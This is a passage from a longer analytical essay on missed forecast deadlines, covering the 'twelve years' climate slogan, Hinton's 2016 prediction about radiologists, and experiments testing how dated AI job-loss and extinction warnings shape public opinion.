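The forecast was that the world would probably reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. Human activity had already caused about 1°C and was adding roughly 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, the remaining half degree would take about 25 years, which puts the middle of the range in the early 2040s. The condition for limiting warming to 1.5°C came from computer models of the economy and climate. In model runs that held warming to 1.5°C or went only slightly over, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were about 45% below their 2010 level, and they reached net zero, where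 people remove as much as they emit, around 2050.

So 2030 was the early end of one range and a checkpoint on the way to 2050, not the date of a catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the forecast range of 12 to 34 years from 2018. The slogan included only the alarming end of that range, just as news agencies had reported only the alarming end of John McAfee's range for Michelangelo infections.

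The Guardian told its readers that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and other outlets followed. For *Stop the Clock*, Herr interviewed Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for one of the IPCC's working groups, who said that the 2030 figure had never been part of its messaging and "came as a surprise". Pidcock thought the slogan had changed from a deadline for cutting emissions to a deadline for saving the world, but the two versions circulated together. In an April 2019 video, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said scientists had given the world "12 years left to cut our emissions in half", which is close to what the IPCC wrote. Earlier that year she had said young people believed the world was "going to end in twelve years if we don't address climate change".

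Protest groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement, as well as the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme, took up the twelve-year figure, according to Pearce and Lindemer in *Communications*. Several prominent climate scientists objected, but the IPCC never issued an official correction. Pearce and Lindemer describe the IPCC's position as awkward because it had spent years building an agreed scientific voice to hold off climate sceptics, and now people who wanted faster action were misreading it.

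### The case against a date

Asayama and colleagues worry most that deadlines could damage the credibility of climate science. A countdown suggests a sudden catastrophe, but most damage from warming will probably be gradual and intermittent. When the deadline passes and the world looks much the same, people may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. Asayama and colleagues add that the message mostly reaches people who are already worried and puts off everyone else.

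Their second worry is that once a parliament has declared a climate emergency, somebody may use it to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away). The effects so far have been mild, at least in Britain, where Parliament's declaration in May 2019 had no legal force and the government then put its target of net zero by 2050 into law through an ordinary vote.

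They also predicted that politicians facing a deadline they could not meet would extend it. One way is to allow an overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down, so the deadline becomes the date when it returns to that level. Another is geoengineering, which would hold the temperature down while emissions continued. They compare this to a loan, because people would later have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely.

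Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford and a lead author of the 2018 report, told Herr that a missed deadline could also produce fatalism. People might conclude that cutting emissions had failed and that only geoengineering was left, even though, he said, "we can always reduce emissions". He also worried about young activists who would one day learn that the slogan was misleading.

### The case for one

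Pidcock disliked the slogan but found it "difficult to argue that it was not effective", given the school strikes and street protests that followed. Herr's more general reason for deadlines is that a task seems more important as its due date approaches.

Dates also help people coordinate. If governments promise only to cut emissions "as soon as possible", no one can show that they have broken the promise. A shared year lets governments check each other's progress and lets companies plan. Voters can also hold ministers to it, if it is near enough that those ministers will still be in politics. For this reason, a 2030 checkpoint is probably more useful than a 2050 target. By November 2026, 167 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new national climate plans, though we don't know how many would have done so without dated targets.

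Governments can also meet a deadline by changing how they measure progress. Herr cites the anthropologist Jason Hickel, who argued that the UN met its goal of halving extreme poverty by 2015 partly by moving the baseline year and changing the poverty line.

### Forty-eight dates that had passed

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe, going back to about 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. The predicted catastrophe was on average 22 years away in forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in later ones.

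A record of 48 failures in 48 attempts is bad, but it counts mainly against forecasters who were sure. If each forecast had been for a 2% chance of disaster and the events had been independent, there would have been about a 38% chance that all 48 failed. At 10% each, that chance would have been under 1%. The forecasts were not independent, because many concerned the same disaster, which weakens the evidence further. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only if it fails.

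Some of Rode and Fischbeck's 79 forecasts were deadlines for action, and a date passing without catastrophe doesn't refute those. In one of their examples, Britain's Prince Charles warned of irreversible collapse unless people acted in time. If he was right, nothing unusual would have happened on the day it became too late.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures make people less willing to take the next forecast seriously. They didn't measure trust, so they restate the cry-wolf hypothesis without testing it. Their more original finding is that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. People are therefore more likely to see confident forecasts, which damage trust in their source the most when they fail.

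### Experiments on the wording

University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes the closest test of the slogan. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly divided more than 1,000 members of an online panel into three groups. One read a news article with the twelve-year deadline, one read an article that refuted the deadline, and one read nothing. Compared with those who read nothing, people who read the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat and were more likely to want the government to make it a priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of despair or disengagement.

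This is decent evidence that a deadline doesn't paralyse people who hear it, but much weaker evidence on whether the deadline helps. The control group read nothing, so an undated article about climate change might have had the same effect. Compared with reading nothing, the article refuting the deadline raised people's sense that they could act but not their support for political action, which doesn't establish that the two articles had different effects. The experiment also couldn't test the main objection, which concerns what people think after the date has passed.

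Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, compared forecasts that gave a year with forecasts that gave the number of years left. They sent a notification to 23,035 users of a news app, saying that drought would displace 700 million people either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". The article was opened by 1.9% of those who saw the date and 2.5% of those who saw the countdown. In another test, 295 people chose whether a $100 donation would go to endangered Andean bears or endangered sea turtles. When the forecast gave the years left until the bears' extinction, 54% chose the bears, compared with 41% when it gave the year. The researchers supplied the money, so this test showed an effect on where people directed a donation, not on how much they gave.

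Countdowns seem to work by making a threat feel closer. Tetik and Faro found that the same interval felt shorter when expressed as a number of years than as a date, and that the difference nearly vanished when the forecast was about a healthy bear population. About 93% of the online climate articles they examined used dates, so the countdown in "twelve years left" was unusual and may help explain why the phrase caught on.

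The gains from such messages are small. In a test of climate messages across 63 countries, making the threat feel closer and more urgent strengthened belief in climate change the most, by 2.3%, according to UVA Darden. Stronger belief may not increase support for policy either. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos about the effects of climate change did not.

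Unlike one experiment on AI and jobs, these experiments didn't vary the year given for the same threat. They therefore can't show whether 2030 alarms people more than 2050, or whether a nearer year makes a forecast harder to believe.

### The deadline almost nobody knew

In 2022 the IPCC reported that global greenhouse gas emissions would have to peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5°C. Newspapers and broadcasters covered this widely, and a lead author told the BBC that the world had reached a "now-or-never point". Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested whether people knew this deadline. In late 2023 they asked 100 British members of parliament (MPs) and 2,002 members of the public to pick the year by which emissions had to peak from six options between 2025 and 2050.

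Just under 15% of each group chose 2025, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. The share was 14% in Chile, 11% in Canada and 10% in Germany, so the public did no better than chance in any of the four countries. Nearly a fifth of the British public chose 2050, perhaps because they were thinking of the net-zero law. Labour MPs did better than Conservatives, with 27% right against about 9%, though each percentage is based on only a few MPs. In Britain, Canada and Germany, people who worried more about climate change came closer to the right answer. This fits Asayama's claim that deadlines mostly reach people who are already concerned, but learning the deadline may also have made them worry.

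A deadline that so few people know about can hardly produce a false-alarm effect when it passes. The 2025 deadline was the latest in a series. In 2016 a Carbon Brief headline gave the world three years to save the 1.5°C target. The next year seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start falling after 2020. When that deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked "Now what?"

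Unlike Browning's earthquake prediction, these warnings were largely right. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, and the 1.5°C limit has slipped out of reach. But a listener who expected a disaster in 2020 saw none, and would need to follow climate policy fairly closely to know this.

### What became of 1.5 degrees

UN officials have stopped talking about preventing 1.5°C of warming. In October 2026 UNEP called exceeding that level "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In UNEP's best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, then declines as countries cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. This would require global emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 from their 2025 level. Existing pledges would cut them by 5–8% and 11–15% by those years.

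The deadline for a 45% cut has thus moved from 2030 to 2035, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covered only carbon dioxide and was measured from 2010. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said that 1.5°C "is still the goal", but that the world would now have to approach it "from above", PBS reported. Asayama and colleagues described almost exactly this move in 2019.

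Once warming is certain to pass a limit, officials can abandon the limit, pretend that it still holds or aim to return to it. The last of these at least keeps pressure on emissions, so it need not be an excuse. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a climate scientist, told Carbon Brief that treating 1.5°C as a long-term limit guarded against weakening the targets. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised UNEP for hardly mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels. A draft agreement expressing "deep concern" that warming would pass 1.5°C collapsed at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, attribute this largely to a dispute over wording on fossil fuels rather than to any argument about dates.

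The IPCC's forecast is coming true near the early end of its range. The world is about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation and will probably pass 1.5°C in 2030, according to *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot the 1.5° climate* (2026), an article by two Australian academics reprinted by Good Good Good. If so, "twelve years" will have been about right as a forecast of when warming would reach 1.5°C. People who remember it that way should trust climate scientists more in 2031, but those who remember it as a forecast of the end of the world, which will have been wrong, may trust them less.

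### Did support for climate policy fall?

In Britain it did. The polling company Deltapoll has asked about the 2050 net-zero law in the same words since 2019, and Fisher (2026), in *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*, gives the results in percent:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60 | 65 | 63 | 56 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 46 |
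| Disapprove | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 19 |

The British public's urgency about net zero has fallen faster than its support for the target. The share wanting net zero sooner than 2050 fell from 54% in 2021 to 29%, according to Research Live's *Drop in support for faster reductions in UK emissions, finds study*. The share who saw no need for net zero by 2050, or wanted no target, rose from 9% to 26%. But 64% still wanted it by 2050 or earlier, well above Deltapoll's 46%, probably because the questions differed.

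Other causes fit the collapse in attention to climate change better than the deadlines do, since the twelve years have not run out and hardly anyone knew about the 2025 deadline. The pollster Akehurst (2026), in *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?*, dates the collapse to around the start of the war in Ukraine and adds that politicians have since polarised over the issue. Deltapoll's figures are consistent with an effect of polarisation. Disapproval rose from 11% to 18% in a poll taken within days of the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, calling net zero by 2050 impossible. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions face voter backlash as energy bills soar* (2026) describes Europeans who still worry about the climate but are losing faith in EU green policies.

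Polls show some pessimism, but little sign of the mass fatalism that critics of deadlines feared. In March 2026, 62% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points from four years earlier (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026). That may simply be an accurate judgment of governments, given the gap between pledges and the cuts required. Most Europeans polled before COP31 thought there was still time to avoid the worst effects, though only with drastic change (YouGov, *Ahead of COP31, where do Europeans stand on climate change?*).

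Attention can also recover without a new deadline. Learmonth (2026) reports in *European attitudes to climate change, net zero and renewable energy* that after the heatwaves of summer 2026, the share of people who named climate change among their top three issues was higher than a year earlier in nine of ten countries, with Sweden the exception.

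## The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists within five years

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton made a famous forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Hinton had helped develop deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, and later won a Nobel Prize. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, according to The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Both dates have now passed, while the 2030 climate deadline is still four years away.

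Most people who repeat the forecast leave out that Hinton said it might take ten years. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI predictions, gives the due date as 2021 and marks the case closed. Many also change what he predicted. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists, but he gave no date by which their jobs would go. He did advise people to stop training radiologists, though, which only makes sense if the jobs were going too. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans says he thinks the forecast about reading scans was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on a lot that was not. Gans also remembers that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

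RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told radiologists at their annual meeting in Chicago that year that AI would not make them obsolete.

### What medical students said

Medical students had to decide whether to specialize in radiology long before anyone could check the forecast. An American radiologist trains for six or seven years after medical school, so a student who chose the specialty in 2017 would qualify in 2023 at the earliest.

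Students in several countries told researchers that AI was putting them off radiology. Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools. According to radRounds, about 320 replied and 70 of them ranked radiology first. Among those who ranked it in their top three, fewer than a third thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but more than two-thirds expected it to reduce demand for them. AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reported that one-sixth of respondents would have put radiology first but had ruled it out because of AI. One-sixth of all respondents would be about 53 people, which is hard to believe when only 70 still put it first. The figure was more likely one-sixth of those who would otherwise have put it first, or about 14 people.

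Health Imaging's headline about an American survey of 463 students, *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology*, is misleading in the same way. Radiology was the first choice of 21.4% of the students when they disregarded AI and 17.7% when they considered it. The drop, about 17 people, is one-sixth of the students who wanted radiology but less than 4% of all the students.

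Surveys that asked vaguer questions got larger numbers. Nearly half of more than 150 members of American radiology interest groups said AI had made them less enthusiastic about radiology, according to Ridley in *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*. In Britain, almost half of the students in one survey said they were less likely to consider radiology (American College of Radiology's *Chapter Champions*). Health Imaging reported that a Rhode Island team found 23% of 532 students would not consider it because of AI and other new technology. But most medical students never become radiologists. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 students in São Paulo and found that 75 had never considered it. Of the 26 who had, 11 had given it up because of AI.

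### What students and hospitals did

In the United States, applications for diagnostic radiology, the main branch of the specialty, at first went up, rising 38.8% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 application cycles, according to HealthExec. *Recent trends in diagnostic radiology application and match rates* (2026) found that competition for posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018 and has followed no consistent trend since. Interest had reached its lowest point before Hinton made his forecast. Marit Health, a company that blames Hinton for today's shortage of radiologists, puts the share of American final-year medical students applying in 2015 at 3.8%, the lowest in 25 years.

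The table uses figures from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, for diagnostic radiology.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training posts | 1,099 | 1,117 | 1,146 | 1,139 | 1,155 | 1,176 | 1,186 | 1,230 |
| Applicants per post | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The small dip in 2019 and 2020, which had reversed by 2022, could be a result of the discouragement that students reported a couple of years earlier. Since 2023 interest has fallen again, by more. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of applicants to diagnostic radiology fell 15.5%, while the number applying to all specialties fell about 2%. In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), a radiologist named uncertainty about AI as one factor. Some students may also have chosen other specialties because of the fierce competition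 in 2023.

Even a real loss of interest could hardly have shrunk the profession, because there were always more applicants than posts. By APDR's count, unfilled posts peaked at 35 in a year, about 3% of the total and far too few to explain a national shortage. The number of new radiologists depended mainly on how many posts hospitals offered, and hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice. In 2026 they offered 1,478 posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology, a record and 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

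Students' fears about AI could matter more from now on. RT Medical, an imaging software company, reports that 1,741 people applied for those 1,478 posts, down from 2,014 applicants in 2023. If fear of AI deterred a sixth of the 1,741, about 1,450 would remain, fewer than the number of posts.

Those who ignored the advice have done well so far. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts the average American radiologist's income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000 for the same year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

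The trainee radiologist who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of the forecast. Others stayed but planned to take the best-paid job they could find and save hard in case the work disappeared. This is a sensible way to prepare when the date is doubtful, because the savings are useful either way. A radiologist who qualified in 2023 may have 30 years of work ahead, so the forecast could come true decades late and still end that person's career early.

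### Why AI could read scans and the jobs stayed

The forecast about AI's ability quickly came partly true. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but it could not do the rest of their reading. Most radiology models detect one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day's scans.

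*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, published in 2022, tested an AI system on part of the British qualifying exam because Hinton's five years were up. Candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The AI passed two of ten mock exams, and the average radiologist passed four. So AI was somewhat behind radiologists on a narrow test of reading X-rays when the first date passed.

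Even if AI had passed every exam, hospitals might have needed just as many radiologists. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients. If AI did all the interpreting, hospitals would need 64 radiologists for every 100 they had before. If the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a 56% increase in scans would bring the number needed back to 100.

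Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and none of them lost their jobs. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner. Economists call demand elastic when people buy much more of something as it gets cheaper or quicker.

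The calculation is less comforting for some radiologists. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes up 90% of their job, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold to keep all of them employed.

Law and liability also slowed the adoption of AI in radiology. US regulators set much stricter requirements for software that reads scans alone than for software that assists a doctor, and they require new approval when a developer retrains a model. Malpractice insurers often cover only scans that a licensed doctor has read, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. In the European Union, a radiologist must sign off on the results, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026).

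Hospitals also had good reason to be careful, because a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals other than the one where it was developed. Radiologists already had experience with an older kind of detection software, which was checking about 74% of American mammograms by 2010. A study of 43 clinics found that the seven using such software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

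These obstacles all applied at once, so it is hard to tell which of them protected radiologists' jobs. If it was mostly demand for scans, radiologists should be safe for a while even as AI improves, but if it was mostly the rules, their jobs depend on regulators keeping those rules.

### Radiology AI in 2026

By early 2026 US regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology (Knowable Magazine). To be cleared, an assistive tool only has to match tools already on the market, not read scans better than a doctor. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way. The systems flag abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft a first interpretation (Wu, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, 2026). Models are also becoming more general. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a general medical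 imaging model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

Some hospital managers now think AI could start replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, claimed more narrowly that AI is right 99.97% of the time about low-risk patients whose scans are essentially normal (Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*). The hospitals and Rad AI have an interest in the answer, since hospitals pay radiologists' salaries and Rad AI sells software for radiologists to use.

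### What Hinton has said since

In 2023, between the two dates in his forecast, Hinton said AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His explanation that he meant only image analysis fits his forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, who do much more than analyze images.

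Hinton was franker in June 2026. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and himself "way early". He had not realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists doing other things, but he did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

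These explanations are better than the ones the Montana sect's leaders gave for their missed dates, because each names a specific mistake that others can check. Hinton has also applied the lesson to his other forecasts. He now expects AI to replace call-centre workers, because cheaper calls will not lead people to make many more of them. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would be able to replace workers in many other jobs in 2026.

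Hinton also played the remark down, saying it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He probably did say it at a hospital, since he had told Mukherjee (2017) so in *AI versus MD*. But the widely quoted version comes from the conference and is on video.

### Has the missed date made people trust AI warnings less?

Commentators have drawn lessons from Hinton's forecast. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, argues that if Hinton could be so wrong about radiology, politicians should not trust their own assumptions enough to impose bans and heavy rules on AI. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) draws a milder lesson, that people should be humble about forecasts but still prepare workers for change. That article's headline refers to a shortage of technologists, who operate the scanners, but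 Hinton's forecast was about radiologists.

Gans argues that radiologists looked like the easiest professionals to replace, so if they are thriving, others should worry less. That is a fair argument about AI systems like those of the past decade. It is weaker for jobs without licences and malpractice insurers, such as programming, and it does not cover AI that can do most of what people do. Herpfer, an economist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, thought most jobs were reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI did not reach general human ability, which the more alarming forecasts predict it will.

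None of this is evidence that Hinton's missed forecast made the public trust AI warnings less. As with the Year 2000 bug, people who cite the forecast may already have distrusted such warnings, and none of the student surveys compares students who knew about it with students who didn't.

The worry that AI would replace radiologists continued after the forecast's date had passed. In a survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, published ten years after the forecast and summarised by RT Medical, 33% of those drawn to radiology said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. Respondents who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50% less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that the belief alone is enough to change career choices, but people who never wanted to be radiologists may be more willing to believe that AI will reduce demand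 for the job. The students may also be reacting to the AI they use every day rather than to anything Hinton said in 2016, when many of them were still at school.

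## An experiment that gave Americans different dates for AI job loss

The radiology surveys could not show whether a forecast had changed anyone's mind, but an experiment that assigns forecasts at random can. In March 2024 two political scientists, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, gave 2,440 American adults different dates for job losses from AI.

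A control group read no forecast. Three other groups read a short text about experts who expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research. Construal level theory, which Menon and Zhang drew on, suggests that the 2026 text should have alarmed people most.

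According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces, shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. The three groups that read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

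UC Merced's news article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes people given shorter timelines as "slightly more anxious", but also reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. Both can be true if readers of the 2026 and 2030 texts were more worried than the control group by a margin small enough to be chance. Neither statement means that a nearer date caused more worry than a distant one, and the paper's abstract rules that out as a general result.

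The 2060 finding is weaker than it looks. If the four groups were about the same size, each had some 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. If the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 and the 2026 text by 0.08, only the 2060 effect would be significant, but the gap between them would be less than half of what is needed to tell them apart. Menon and Zhang also compared three texts with the control group on about eight outcomes, making about 24 comparisons. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

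The null results rule out a large effect of the date on support for these policies, but not a small one. With a group of 610, the experiment could miss a difference of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the date could still move opinion by the two or three points a campaigner might hope for.

### Why the nearer dates may not have mattered

Menon and Zhang thought people might have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. They did not measure how credible the forecasts seemed, so this is a guess, but a Swedish survey from the same year gives it some support. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 people whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28% thought it would, and most of them expected it to take more than 20 years. Someone who expects it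 that late would find 2060 more believable than 2026.

People seem to find the consequences easier to believe than the technology, though. In the same survey, 41% expected AI to cause a major increase in unemployment and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, even though only 28% expected machines to match humans at every job. In a late 2024 survey of the United States, Germany and Italy, 66% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years. Many Americans who read that AI would replace workers by 2030 may therefore have learned nothing new.

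Credibility also doesn't explain why a distant date would raise worry about losing a job. A worker who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060. If the effect was real, readers given the 2060 date were probably thinking of their children, or of workers in general, and paying little attention to the date.

Focus groups run by a message-testing project in 2026 suggest that describing a real incident can make warnings about AI more believable. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people in the first round dismissed future dangers as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers added a plain account of a recent AI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and future problems stopped seeming implausible. But the new script also dropped its references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei,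 who run AI companies, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving them out.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blame a different obstacle, exponential growth bias, which is people's habit of underestimating anything that keeps doubling. Readers who expect steady progress will think it unrealistic that AI could speed up its own development, however carefully a scenario's dates were worked out. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and extinction the least. Menon and Zhang's subject, job loss, was therefore one of the most promising, but the nearer dates still added nothing.

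Menon and Zhang took their results to mean that "Americans' beliefs about automation risks are stubborn". An earlier paper by Zhang, *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), had also concluded that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. But *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that people in the United States and Germany became less concerned when given scientific information on automation's likely effects on the labour market. How much they responded depended on their prior beliefs. Information that contradicts people's fears may be able to change their beliefs more than a warning that repeats them.

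A paragraph may be too little to change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after about an hour of argument at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one.

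This is an impressive result for newcomers, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the event had no control group. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, and some people may have agreed out of politeness. Even so, 61% of the 89 gave the same answer before and after. Since an hour with an advocate didn't change most answers in a sympathetic audience, Menon and Zhang's readers were probably not unusually stubborn.

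Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that how likely workers think they are to lose their own jobs to automation affects which policies they favour. UC Merced reports that the readers in Menon and Zhang's experiment expected automation somewhat sooner than before but did not meaningfully revise when they thought job losses would come. A forecast that barely changes what people expect for themselves can do little, through those expectations, to change their views on basic income.

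### Warnings that gave no date

Short texts can change some answers, so their weakness is not the whole explanation either. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, between February and June 2024. Some people saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

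In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

The experiments were mainly meant to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as many critics of such warnings argue. The results showed no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

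That is good evidence about what readers think a few minutes after seeing headlines. Critics also worry that discussion of extinction takes up the time of legislators, journalists and funders, and a survey of readers can't settle that. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, still advise campaigners to lead with everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this advice fits what people already worry about, but not that warnings of extinction would reduce their concern about everyday harms.

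Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing what warnings lead people to do. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Everyone outside the control group read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and had to answer questions about it correctly to continue. There was an optimistic version that predicted higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic version that predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced version that combined the two. The table shows the change from the control group, in percentage points. A dash means no clear effect or none reported.

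| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gave pro-market arguments | +8.3 | +2.9 | – |
| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | – |

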